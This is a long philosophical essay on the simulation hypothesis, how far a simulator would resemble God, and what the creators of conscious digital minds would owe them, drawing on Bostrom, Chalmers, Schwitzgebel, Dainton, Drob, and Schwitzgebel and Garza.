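# The simulator as god, and the ethics of creating digital minds

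## The simulation hypothesis and the idea of a natural creator

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that we live, and have always lived, in a computer simulation. Any beings who created and run the simulation are its simulators. In some versions, we have biological brains but live in an artificial world, as in the film *The Matrix*. In the version that philosophers discuss most, our minds also run on the computer, which makes us sims, or beings whose minds are part of a simulation.

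If we live in a simulation, the simulators made our world and could presumably alter it, which is why writers on the subject often use the word "god". People who built conscious beings on computers would have roughly the same relationship to those beings. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether it lives inside a simulated world or acts in ours. A being has moral status when its own welfare must count in our moral decisions. Whether digital minds are possible and whether they would have moral status are questions that matter even to somebody who finds the simulation hypothesis absurd. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks digital minds would have moral status if they were conscious.

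### Bostrom's three possibilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the hypothesis its best-known defence in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argues that a far more advanced civilisation, which he calls posthuman, could run ancestor-simulations, or detailed simulations of the mental lives of its forebears. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so about a millionth of its capacity for one second would be enough. The estimate is this low because the simulators need not simulate the whole physical world. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, for example, and fill in other fine detail only when somebody observes it.

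Bostrom concludes from this that at least one of three claims must be true: almost no civilisation at our level survives to become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation runs many ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage, *b* the share of those that take an interest in ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If every simulation repeats one whole history, the number of people in a history cancels out, and the proportion of sims among all people with human-type experiences is

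*abN* / (*abN* + 1).

If, for example, one civilisation in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a billion, then *abN* is 1,000 and sims make up 99.9% of the total. Since *N* could be enormous, the proportion of sims is small only if *a* or *b* is very close to zero.

To get from "most people are sims" to "I am probably a sim", Bostrom needs one more principle. He thinks that if you can't tell from your experience whether you are a sim, your confidence that you are one should equal the fraction of people who are. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you haven't been tested for it, your confidence that you carry it should equal the fraction of the population that does.

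Bostrom does not conclude that we are sims. In 2003 he advised spreading one's confidence "roughly evenly" over the three possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) still speaks only of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number. One can accept his argument and reject the hypothesis by judging it more likely that civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, or that those able to run them have no interest in doing so.

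### From 25% to almost nothing

Chalmers, who devoted about half of his book *Reality+* (2022) to the hypothesis, does put a number on it, but he first rewrites the argument. In *Précis of Reality+*, he uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent sims from greatly outnumbering other humanlike beings, and concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims. Bostrom's first two possibilities are sim blockers. Chalmers adds that conscious sims might be impossible or take too much computing power, or that simulators might avoid making them. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he complains that Bostrom's division of the possibilities is fairly arbitrary. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious, and it is hard to see why such a contestable claim should be an assumption while extinction is listed as a possibility.

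The estimate itself has two steps, which Chalmers went through aloud in the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), a podcast interview. Are conscious humanlike simulations possible at all? He is at least 50% confident that they are. If they are possible, will anybody create many of them? Again he says more than 50%, since it takes only some civilisations that eventually make a great many. Half of a half is a quarter, and if most humanlike beings are sims then we probably are too, so he arrives at 25% or more. (He adds an assumption that the two steps are roughly independent. He hardly needs it, because he framed the second question as "if they are possible".)

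Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gives the hypothesis a far lower probability, between 0.1% and 1%, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024). *1% Skepticism* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) lists the usual grounds for doubt. Digital computers may be incapable of consciousness, civilisations may never get far enough to run such simulations, and the principle about the stretch of DNA may not carry over to sims. Also, if we are sims, our evidence about what future computers can do is evidence only about a simulated world, which seems to undercut the argument that relied on it. Schwitzgebel thought these worries were legitimate but that none justified a credence of zero.

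Bostrom replies to the last worry that if we are sims, the third possibility is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning works. Either way, one of the three possibilities is true, but this doesn't establish how likely the third is. Chalmers's and Schwitzgebel's estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of somewhere between 25 and 250, and neither has a measurement that could change the other's mind.

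### Would a simulated brain be conscious?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, does not take the hypothesis seriously. He questions why anybody would go to the trouble of running so many simulations, but his main doubt is about consciousness. Bostrom and Chalmers both rely on substrate independence, the idea that a mind depends on the pattern of activity in a system and not on what the system is made of. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) treats substrate independence as a matter of degree and thinks there is little of it.

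Godfrey-Smith first asks how perfect the simulated brain that Chalmers had readers imagine must be. If one process takes a millisecond longer, the copy differs slightly from the original, and for all we know the experience differs slightly too. Besides the spikes that neurons send to one another, brains have slower electrical oscillations across large regions. Drawing on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends on the two together. The oscillations prime or suppress spikes, and a neuron that fires slightly earlier or later joins a different group of active neurons. A computer can store numbers that describe such an oscillation, but he argues that this only represents the process, and that consciousness would need the process itself or some material copy of it.

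Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a sim need only be humanlike, not an exact match for any actual brain. Brains are noisy enough that a neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did, so no brain can rely on exact timing, and a simulation has to be only as precise as the noise allows. The parts of a running computer also affect one another, and on his view they can reproduce the structure of the oscillations as well as describe it. He also uses a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace someone's neurons while the person keeps behaving normally. He thinks it would be odd if the person's experience faded away and they never reported it.

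The point about noise seems right, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Chalmers more or less admits this when he says that the real issue is what level of detail matters for consciousness. He suspects that neuron replacement may become practical in the coming decades and give us evidence. But the evidence would consist of what the patients said and did, and a replacement good enough to preserve behaviour would preserve their reports whether or not it preserved their experience.

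Chalmers's fallback argument is that even a sceptic should give 10% to the claim that conscious humanlike sims are possible and 10% to the claim that somebody will make many, which still leaves a 1% chance of both. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) accepts the first 10% but rejects the second. He considers it "extremely unlikely", well below 1%, that anyone would create billions of simulated people with experiences such as hot showers and skateboard crashes.

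The second figure matters a great deal for whether we are sims, but much less for the ethics of making digital minds, where a single conscious creation is enough to raise the question of what its maker owes it. For the first figure, Godfrey-Smith's 10% is not negligible, and many specialists give much higher estimates. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, though people who choose to study digital minds may be more inclined than most to believe in them.

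### Simulation realism

Chalmers holds that the things in a simulated world are real, though made of computation. On this view, which is called simulation realism, if sims are possible and conscious, their lives are not a sham spent among trees and houses that do not exist. In his précis, Chalmers starts from physics, where a photon is whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons. In a simulation, something digital plays that role, so the simulation contains digital photons. The same reasoning applies to tables and cats, and most of a sim's everyday beliefs turn out to be true.

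The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we know directly from experience what it is for things to be laid out in space, and that nothing inside the computer is laid out that way. Chalmers answers in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that relativity has already ruled out the absolute space of naive experience, yet it is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

A sim in pain would be in pain whether or not its table was real, so moral status does not depend on this dispute. The dispute does affect how much else in a sim's life can have value. If simulation realism is right, a sim can really build a house, and harm to the house is a real loss. But simulation realism does not show that the other people in a simulation have minds, and Chalmers concedes to another critic, Grace Helton, that a world where everyone else lacked consciousness would be a very bad one to live in. It also does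 not apply to things that the simulators never simulated. Schwitzgebel points out that a simulation might contain just one city, or might have started ten years ago with everybody's earlier memories already in place.

### Bostrom's theogony

In a few paragraphs near the end of his 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that the posthumans who run a simulation are in some ways like gods to the people inside it. They created the simulated world, are more intelligent than its inhabitants, and can monitor everything that happens there. They can also interfere in its workings, even in ways that break its physical laws. Bostrom calls these analogies "loose", and the simulators are natural beings who obey the laws of nature at their own level of reality.

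Simulations can also nest. A simulated civilisation might become posthuman and run its own simulations, much as one computer can run a program that imitates another. Our simulators might then be simulated too, and so might theirs. Bostrom calls them demigods, and notes that all except those at the fundamental level are open to sanctions from more powerful gods at the levels below. He suggests that more thought along these lines could lead to a "naturalistic theogony", an account of the gods' origins that would study the structure of the hierarchy and the constraints on everyone in it.

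The main constraint on conduct is fear of punishment, or hope of reward, by simulators at the level below, who could also give sims an afterlife by running them again in another simulation. Nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level, so everybody has to consider this possibility, including the civilisation that is there. Its good behaviour would give everyone above it a further reason to behave well, and Bostrom imagines a universal ethical imperative arising from self-interest alone.

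A sim that is unsure who is watching has a selfish reason to be good only if its simulators are likely to reward goodness. They might reward entertaining behaviour instead, or nothing. Bostrom says only that they would "perhaps" use moral criteria. In the FAQ he adds one consideration in favour, that the simulators might descend from earlier humans who recognised familiar moral norms. He also says there that the hypothesis has no very radical implications for how we ought to live.

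### Steinhart's endless levels

In *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2010) works out what a theology based on Bostrom's argument would look like, leaving aside how strong the argument is. Our universe, at level 0, runs on a computer built by a civilisation in the level 1 universe. That universe runs on a computer at level 2, and so on without end. Steinhart says that any stopping place would be arbitrary, and that whatever makes it plausible that our universe is a simulation makes it just as plausible for the next one down. Each deeper universe lasts longer than the one it contains, since its computer needs at least one step to start the simulation and one to end it. Each deeper civilisation is also more intelligent and more powerful.

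This goes well beyond Bostrom's argument, and it is the weakest step in the paper. Someone who gives a 25% probability to our universe being a simulation, and 25% again to each further level, should give about 6% to there being two levels below us, about 0.1% to there being five, and zero to an endless series. Limited computing power is another problem. Bostrom expects that simulators might step in before a simulated civilisation used too much of it, in which case most civilisations would never run simulations of their own.

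Assuming the series exists, Steinhart uses it to rebuild two old arguments for the existence of God. The cosmological argument is that the chain of causes must begin with a first cause, and the standard objection is that the chain might go back forever. Leibniz replied that even an endless chain needs an explanation. If a geometry book had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one, we could explain any copy by the one before it, but not why such books exist at all. Steinhart applies the same reasoning to computers. Each finite computer owes its existence to a deeper one, but the whole series remains unexplained, and he argues that the best explanation is an infinite computer beneath all of them. Unlike the others, which are software running on the level below, this computer is only hardware, and Steinhart identifies it with God.

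His design argument follows the same path. The traditional version moves from the complexity of the universe to an intelligent designer. If we are sims, our designer is the civilisation at level 1, which had its own designer, and Steinhart places God at the limit of the sequence, as an infinitely intelligent designer whom nobody designed. But a sequence can go on for ever without reaching a limit, as the whole numbers do. Steinhart adds the limit by a further rule, so the design argument depends mainly on the claim that an infinite computer is the best explanation, which raises the question of what explains the infinite computer. His answer is that creative minds find interesting things worth making, and that this principle explains itself as well as everything else. He admits that the principle is close to trivial, but says that other theories of a self-justifying God are no better off.

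Steinhart thinks the God his argument leads to belongs to Neoplatonism, the school of late ancient philosophy that began with Plotinus. Whereas the God of traditional theism creates the world, in Neoplatonism reality flows from a single source, the One, down through a series of levels, each of which produces the next and is less perfect than its source. Steinhart's hierarchy of computers fits this pattern closely. God sustains the whole hierarchy, but the simulators one level above us produce our world. Steinhart also includes the Neoplatonic return of the soul to its source. Simulators could keep a record of a dead sim and recreate it at their own level, and their simulators could do the same, so a person would move towards God through a series of lives.

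At the end of the paper, Steinhart admits he remains suspicious of infinite regresses, including his own. All his arguments work backwards to a source, and he would have liked one that moved forwards, because much of the modern theology that interests him is about progress.

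## How far a simulator would resemble God

Steinhart's God lies beneath an endless series of simulators. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) considers only the simulator nearest to us, in a chapter called "Is God a hacker in the next universe up?" The comparison is with the God of classical theism, a perfect being who made everything else that exists, can do anything, knows everything and is wholly good. In his précis of the book, Chalmers concludes that a simulator may have some of the properties of a traditional god, but not all of them.

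### The maker of one world

A simulator resembles God only partly as a creator. By definition it created the simulated world, but the God of classical theism created everything apart from himself. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers compared the simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who makes the local world but is not in charge of the rest of reality. The simulator also has an origin of its own and needs the hardware to keep working.

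A simulator may not have designed the world it runs. Schwitzgebel allows that the designers may have been others of its kind, or beings of a somewhat different kind. The simulator might have bought our universe as a finished product and simply started it. In classical theism, one being designs, creates and sustains the world, whereas in a simulation a different being could fill each of these roles, and another could own the computer.

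### Power and knowledge

Schwitzgebel lists many things that a simulator could perhaps do. It could delete our world, copy it or permanently change its laws. It could pause us without our noticing, or restart our world from a saved point with a few details altered, which would in a sense change the past. It would exist outside our space and could survive the end of our world. He says all this might be true of "some foolish adolescent gamer living in their parents' basement".

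The gamer's power over us depends on access to the computer. A friend with his password would have just as much power over us, and neither of them could work miracles in their own world. Power over the computer also doesn't guarantee control over events in the simulated world. A simulator who had programmed only the basic laws of physics might be able to destroy that world without being able to repair anything in it. To cure one child's cancer, for example, the simulator would have to find the numbers that represent the tumour and work out what to put in their place.

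Chalmers said in an interview with the magazine Nautilus, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), that simulators may be "in a position to know" what goes on in our universe, which is less than knowing it. A simulator could look up the state of any atom, but it might have a billion other worlds to look at, or might never look.

A simulator would not automatically know the future either. Barry Dainton points out in *Natural evil* that a complex system, particularly one with living things in it, may be impossible to predict for anyone who isn't omniscient. The only way to find out what such a world will do is to build it and watch. A simulator could run our world ahead, see what happened and rewind, but the people in the trial run would already have lived through whatever the simulator wanted to know about.

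A larger difference is that the God of classical theism knows what every creature feels, whereas a simulator could have a complete record of a sim's brain and still not know whether the sim felt anything. The reasons for doubt are the same ones that divide Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith. The simulator could therefore watch a plague in perfect detail without knowing whether anyone was suffering.

### A rival to the design argument

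Many recent versions of the design argument start from fine-tuning, the fact that the constants of physics seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life. *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, a blog post that condenses and expands on Parker Settecase's paper about *Reality+*, explains how Chalmers adapts the argument. He suggests that the apparent design may be real, but the work of a natural being at the next level of reality.

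The move has a precedent in Hume. Everett (2010) recounts in *An Argument for Humean Creationism* that Hume treated the view that our creators were imperfect beings much like ourselves as a reasonable alternative to Christian belief. Moti Mizrahi applies the idea to fine-tuning in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2017). The argument for God has to infer a designer from fine-tuning, and then infer that the designer is supernatural and has immense power and knowledge. The hypothesis that there are many universes with different constants weakens the first inference, and Mizrahi argues that the simulation hypothesis weakens the second in much the same way.

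The point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that the apparent design is as likely if a simulator made our world as if God made it directly. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

P(God | design) / P(simulator | design) = P(God) / P(simulator),

and the evidence leaves the odds between the two where they were. It may still make both more probable, at the expense of there being no designer. So the argument is an odd one for an atheist to welcome, and according to Nautilus, Chalmers does say that the simulation hypothesis has led him to take the idea of a god more seriously than any other argument has.

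The blogger replies that a simulator would explain our origin but not the universe's. The simulator and its technology would look at least as designed as we do, so they would need explaining too. Naturalists can partly answer this by saying, as a post on the religion website Patheos does, that the designers evolved in their own universe. That would explain the simulator's brain, but not why the laws of its universe make evolution and computers possible. Dainton adds that those laws must permit technology powerful enough to simulate whole worlds, which some people would take as a sign of design in itself.

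The blogger's reply works against anyone who thinks a simulator explains all apparent design everywhere. But Mizrahi needs to show only that we can't infer a supernatural designer from how our world looks, and asking about design in the simulator's universe doesn't restore that inference. The theist would have to argue from the constants of a universe that nobody here has observed.

Chalmers also raises the old question of where God came from. *Reality Minus*, a hostile review in The New Atlantis, complains that he seems barely aware of how easily classical theism answers it. The classical answer is that God could not have failed to exist and so needs no cause, which nobody would say of a simulator. But this answer belongs to the cosmological argument, and Dainton thinks that people who accept that argument can still accept it inside a simulation. God would have created the base level of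 reality, and simulators would have created our part of it.

### Would a good simulator allow this?

Chalmers told Nautilus that he saw no particular reason to expect a simulator to be especially good or wise. Schwitzgebel thinks the evidence points to something worse. Like natural theologians, he infers the maker's character from the state of the world. He argues that since the world contains tooth decay and the Holocaust, the simulator either cannot prevent such things or prefers not to.

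If the simulator cannot intervene, Schwitzgebel calls it pathetic. It launched a world of billions of conscious people without even the means to give Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have recognised as a miracle. He finds this less likely than a simulator that chooses not to intervene, since anyone able to create a world can probably adjust it. If the simulator chooses not to act, it is cruel or indifferent. It might be an adolescent who enjoys our little guns and uniforms, or a scientist who sees us as lab animals.

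Schwitzgebel considers two traditional defences of a God who permits suffering. Leibniz held that this is the best of all possible worlds, which implies that giving Hitler a heart attack would have led to something even worse. Eleonore Stump has suggested that God allows each person only the suffering that gives them the best chance to flourish. Following Hume, Schwitzgebel grants that somebody already certain of an omnipotent and benevolent God might reasonably believe such things, but he doubts that anyone who examined the world first would arrive at them. He would rather have "a large, stable rock" at the bottom of reality than a simulator. He concludes that a simulated world is worse than one where the same suffering comes from indifferent nature, just as it is worse for a child to die by murder or neglect than by an unforeseeable accident.

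Chalmers replies that this is the problem of evil, the argument that the suffering in the world is evidence against a creator who is both powerful and good. On his view, the simulation hypothesis combines two claims, that somebody created our world and that computation underlies it, and only the first bears on suffering. Schwitzgebel should therefore hope that there is no creator of any kind. The usual defences of God also apply to a simulator, such as the defence that the good in our world may outweigh the evil, so that making it was better than not making it. Chalmers considers such defences about as convincing for a simulator as for God, and he suspects that any creator of our world is "at best morally imperfect".

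The defences don't apply equally to God and a simulator. A simulator has excuses that God lacks, including one that Schwitzgebel leaves out, that it may not know we are conscious. But a theist may have independent reasons to believe that God is good, and nobody has such reasons for a simulator. Suffering also counts against the existence of the classical God, because goodness is part of his definition, whereas it counts only against a simulator's character.

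Susan Schneider, another philosopher in the same symposium, argued that a simulator would probably be an AI system with the biases and misinformation of existing ones. Chalmers finds it quite plausible that the simulator would be an AI. He hopes that an AI advanced enough to simulate a universe would have made progress on those faults, but he admits that the amount of bias and misinformation in our world is evidence for Schneider's view.

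Finally, Chalmers says an imperfect creator might not make things worse *for us*, because we already know how much suffering there is. Schwitzgebel could agree. A murdered child is no more dead than a child killed by accident, but the murder is worse because of what somebody did. The two differ more over the future. Chalmers says belief in an imperfect creator might reasonably make us more afraid of a sudden end to the world and more hopeful of an afterlife. But the hope depends on the simulator's character as much as the fear does, and a simulator who allowed the Holocaust might provide an afterlife nobody would want.

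Schwitzgebel also fears that we might live in a small simulation, of one city or of one person for ten minutes, since small simulations would take fewer resources than large ones and might be common. Chalmers answers that even if there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people would live in the large ones. He also doubts that anybody could simulate New York alone, since New Yorkers remember long video calls with people in California, and faking those calls would take something close to simulated Californians. Still, he gives at least a 10% chance that our simulation is small, if we are in one. Combined with his 25% for the simulation hypothesis, that gives at least a 2.5% chance that much of what we care about does not exist.

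### Blaming the simulators

A theist might welcome imperfect simulators, because they could take the blame for natural evil, the suffering that comes from disease, earthquakes and so on. Theists often say that God permits murder and torture so that humans can be free, but that does not explain natural evil. Dainton cites a 2016 estimate that childhood cancers cause about 80,000 deaths a year. Elephants have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours and humans have one, and he asks why an all-powerful God could not have given us the same protection.

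Alvin Plantinga and C. S. Lewis suggested that Satan or some other corrupt power might be responsible for natural evil. Dainton gives this role to simulators. In his account, God created the base level of reality, which has far less natural evil, and free beings there built simulations. Whoever chose the settings for ours is responsible for its diseases, much as the designers of a violent video game are responsible for its violence. Natural evil then becomes a kind of moral evil, and the explanation requires nothing supernatural apart from God. In the second century, the Gnostic teacher Basilides similarly taught that lesser deities had made a descending series of 365 heavens, of which our world is the lowest.

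Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can also use this solution, because Dainton counts worlds in which a computer feeds experiences to biological brains, and even artificial physical worlds like the enclosed town in the film *The Truman Show*.

The solution helps a defender of God less than it first appears to. The defender must explain why God permits suffering as well as why God causes it, and God could stop the simulators. Dainton considers the objection that a good God would have chosen laws of nature under which nobody could build such worlds. He answers that the laws of our own world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated worlds may be happy. But he has to assume for the moment that our world is not simulated. If his theory is right, simulators chose our laws, so those laws are no guide to what God would permit. The defender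 is left with the appeal to freedom, and must now argue that the freedom of some programmers justifies allowing all the disease in our history.

The philosopher David Kyle Johnson argued in 2011 that anybody who adopts Dainton's solution must accept that programmers, not God, most likely designed our universe. Dainton agrees that many theists will dislike this. He adds that believers who are certain God exists, and who find no better explanation of natural evil, should conclude that we almost certainly live in a simulation. But if God could coexist with our diseases only if our world were simulated, then God's existence can be no more probable than the simulation hypothesis, which is 1% at most on Schwitzgebel's estimate.

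### Worship and the word "god"

On page 144 of *Reality+*, Chalmers says he wouldn't consider our simulator a god even if she were all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. To be a god "in the genuine sense", he says, a being must be worthy of worship, and she is not. He writes that "no possible being is worthy of worship" and calls this the more fundamental reason for his atheism. If the God of Abraham exists, Chalmers will respect and admire him, and even be in awe of him, but won't feel bound to worship him.

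The blogger objects that Chalmers never argues for his claim that no possible being is worthy of worship. He moves to it from not thinking that any qualities could make a being worthy, then asks what could and leaves the question open. Most people in history have thought that some qualities would. And if we owe respect, admiration and awe in proportion to power, knowledge and goodness, perhaps we owe them without limit to a being who has all three without limit.

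The objection is fair. Chalmers remarks that a God who demands worship doesn't deserve it, but that rules out only gods who demand it. The blogger's own case is also incomplete. People who worship usually submit to what they worship, and unlimited admiration does not obviously require submission. The blogger also stretches worship to cover a whole way of life, including philosophy and football, and Chalmers might not object to using such activities to honour a being he admired.

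The blogger reads Chalmers as arguing that a simulator is more probable than God because God would have to be worthy of worship and nothing can be. If that were his argument, it would fail. Even if nothing deserves worship, the being Christians worship could still exist, with all his power, knowledge and goodness, though Chalmers would not call him a god.

Schwitzgebel does not think a god has to deserve worship. "If Zeus is a god, then our simulator is a god," he writes. He treats "god" as a relational term, like "landlord", so the same being can be a god relative to our world and an ordinary person in its own. He notes that Chalmers seems to agree on page 128 of the book before drawing back on page 144, and he considers their difference terminological.

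He is right about the label, because two people who agree on what a simulator can do, what it knows and how it treats us can still disagree over whether to call it a god, and no further fact about the simulator would settle the matter. Chris Sunami (2019), in *Saints & Simulators 18*, credits Bostrom with demonstrating the probability of God's existence, which makes sense only if "God" can mean something closer to Zeus than to the creator of everything. But whether our simulator is good and whether anything could deserve worship are questions of substance, not wording, and the answers would affect how a believer ought to live.

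### A God defined by power

Sanford Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God*, supplies some of the argument missing from Chalmers's page, at least for simulators. He assumes only that a simulation of a world like ours is logically possible, and proposes a test he calls simulation compatibility, under which an adequate conception of God must hold whether or not our world is simulated.

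The God of the Bible creates the world, issues commands, works miracles and receives the dead into heaven. A simulator could do all of this. Even someone who died and met God in heaven could not rule out that heaven was part of the simulation. Drob concludes that such acts cannot make a being worthy of worship, and that we would have no more reason to venerate a simulator than a powerful monarch. Praying to a simulator might work in the same way that petitioning a king might. He argues that even infinite power would not be enough, because Steinhart's infinite computer could have it and still be sadistic.

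Drob looks to values instead. If we found ourselves in another world, measurements could convince us that light had a different speed there, but no evidence could convince us that torturing children was right. He infers that values, unlike the laws of physics, hold in every world, simulated or not. He identifies the divine with mind and its values. On this view, a personal creator could be divine only if goodness were part of its essence rather than something it produced by command.

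The argument against power is the stronger half of the case. If a finite being could perform every miracle in scripture, the miracles alone do not show that whoever performed them is good or is the source of all reality. But the argument does not show that the God of the Bible is finite. Many classical theists already hold that God is good by nature, so they could accept Drob's test and claim that God passes it.

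The argument for values depends on our inability to imagine evidence that would persuade us torture is right. A simulator who could edit our minds might have given us that inability, along with the rest of our moral sense. The blogger challenges Chalmers by asking why sims should expect to have genuine moral knowledge. Chalmers said in the Future of Life Institute interview that ethics and meaning come from ourselves, our consciousness and our interactions, not from whoever created us. On that view, we don't need to ask what the simulator approves of, but we still couldn't check whether it had tampered with our judgement.

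## What the makers of digital minds would owe them

If ethics does not come from whoever created us, it presumably applies to creators too. In chapter 18 of *Reality+*, Chalmers considers simulations that we might run ourselves. He imagines an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated people were conscious, and perhaps acceptable if they were not.

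### Consciousness or suffering

Chalmers holds that a being with no capacity for consciousness has no moral status, and that a being with that capacity has at least a little. He tests this with a trolley problem. A trolley is about to kill one conscious human. You can steer it onto another track, where it will kill five philosophical zombies, which are nearly identical to humans but have no inner life. Most of the people he has polled would kill the zombies.

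The poll suggests that consciousness matters, but it doesn't show that consciousness is all that matters. Chalmers's own intuition is less clear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. He also told the Future of Life Institute that he wasn't convinced consciousness was the only thing that mattered morally, and that intelligence, planning or reasoning might matter somewhat without it.

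Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer held that a being matters morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers's counterexample is the philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. It perceives, thinks and pursues goals, but never feels pleasure or pain. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and that a Vulcan matters about as much as an ordinary human.

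Someone could reply that killing the Vulcan is wrong because it wants to go on living. Chalmers therefore adds a Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies, and says that killing this one would be monstrous too. I find this verdict less obvious, whether or not Singer's view is right, because nothing this Vulcan feels or wants counts against its death.

If a company built an AI that was conscious but could not suffer or enjoy anything, it would owe the AI nothing on Singer's view and about as much as it owes a human on Chalmers's.

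### Five sims or one human

Chalmers then asks whether we may kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He says no, because full simulations of human beings would be conscious in much the same way as we are. Some readers may find it absurd to let a human die for the sake of computer processes, so he reverses the case and asks whether our simulators, if we are in a simulation, may kill five of us to save one of them. He says that from our perspective they may not, even if they have the power.

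The reversal works against anyone who thinks that sims matter less simply because their world runs on our computer. They would have to accept that we matter less if our world runs on somebody else's. But the argument assumes that a moral rule stays the same whoever applies it. Without that premise, a simulator could agree that killing us is wrong from our perspective but hold that it is fine from its own. Many people accept some partiality and would let a parent save their own child before five strangers. Far fewer would let the parent kill the strangers to save the child, which is the closer comparison because the trolley driver kills people.

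The reversal also doesn't show that the sims we make would be conscious, because in the reversed case we are the sims, and we know we are conscious. Someone who doubts that a computer could have experiences, as Godfrey-Smith does, can say that the reversed case probably never arises.

The driver's choice depends on how likely the sims are to be conscious. Let *p* be the probability that the five sims are conscious, and suppose that conscious sims count equally with humans. Steering towards the sims then causes 5*p* expected deaths of conscious beings, against one on the other track. A driver who wants to minimise such deaths should therefore spare the sims only if *p* is above 20%. Chalmers gives a probability of at least 50% that conscious humanlike sims are possible. If every such sim were conscious once any could be, steering towards the five would cause at least 2.5 expected deaths, so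 the driver should spare them. Godfrey-Smith's 10% would give 0.5 expected deaths, so the driver should steer towards the sims.

The example also doesn't establish equal status. If the sims are certainly conscious and moral weight adds up across individuals, five sims outweigh one human as long as each counts for more than a fifth of a human. Chalmers bases equal status on his claims that consciousness is what matters and that these sims have the same kind as ours. He considers the views that people in the top-level universe have a higher status and that brief simulations count for less, and finds both somewhat implausible.

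### What making a being adds

The duties that come with equal moral status would apply as much to a stranger who came across a running simulation as to the person who built it. A creator would have further obligations to a being because they made it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that we would have such obligations to any AI with a human-like capacity for reasoning, joy and suffering.

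They start from the principle that two beings can differ in moral status only if there is some relevant difference between them, and propose that only psychological and social differences are relevant. What a being is made of therefore doesn't matter in itself. Its relationship to its maker can matter because that relationship is social, but they think it counts in the creature's favour.

The opposite view is that a creature owes its maker everything. Suppose you build a robot of this kind for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and you answer that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had. A rancher might defend killing a happy steer in the same way, since the steer would never have existed if nobody had wanted the meat.

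Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure about the steer, but they reject the argument for the robot. They compare the robot's case to that of a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday, then decide they would prefer a boat and kill him painlessly. The couple would never have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. The boy in some sense owes them his existence, but that doesn't give them the right to kill him.

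The decision to create such an AI, on this view, is about as serious and irrevocable as the decision to have a child. Its makers must support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They may also be able to set its normal level of happiness, which makes them directly responsible for much of its joy and suffering. Somebody who managed a world of conscious sims, and could send disasters or raise the dead there, would have "the obligations of a god", probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering. (Schwitzgebel's complaint about our own simulator is in effect that it has neglected this duty.)

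It is less clear that the extra duty comes from making the being. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that similar burdens fall on someone who buys and launches an AI or adopts one from a previous caretaker, though neither made it. The duty of support seems to come from the AI's dependence on someone and that person's power over its life. A maker could then pass the duty to a competent successor, and would owe less support to an AI that could look after itself. But the maker cannot pass on responsibility for the AI's basic design, such as the choice to build a mind prone to misery, even if the new owner is kind.

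### Applying the same test to God

Philosophers of religion disagree about what duties God and humans have to each other as creator and created. If humans made a new kind of rational being, the same question would arise with humans as the creators. That case could test any claim that making someone is enough to create a duty, because a single instance of making someone without the duty arising would refute the claim.

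Few people would say that a conscious AI ought to worship the company that trained it. If it has no such duty, a human duty to worship God cannot rest only on God having made us, and a believer must appeal to something else, such as God's perfect goodness. A believer who thinks being created is enough must accept that conscious AI systems would owe us worship.

One tradition, perhaps going back to Locke, bases God's authority on something like a property right in what he made. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that denying an AI full moral status because somebody legally owns it would be about as odious as denying it to a human slave for that reason. Anyone who agrees must find another basis for God's authority or explain why God's kind of making is special. A theist could say that God made the world from nothing, which neither an engineer nor a simulator could claim, because both rearrange materials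 that already exist.

How much gratitude a created being owes its maker seems to depend on why the maker created it and how well the maker cared for it. Children may owe their parents thanks for years of care, and perhaps for life itself if their parents wanted it to be good for them. A company that built a mind to sell it has a weaker claim to gratitude, as would a gamer who started our world for fun. A theist who believes that God created us out of love can therefore hold that we owe God gratitude without holding that an AI owes it to its manufacturer.

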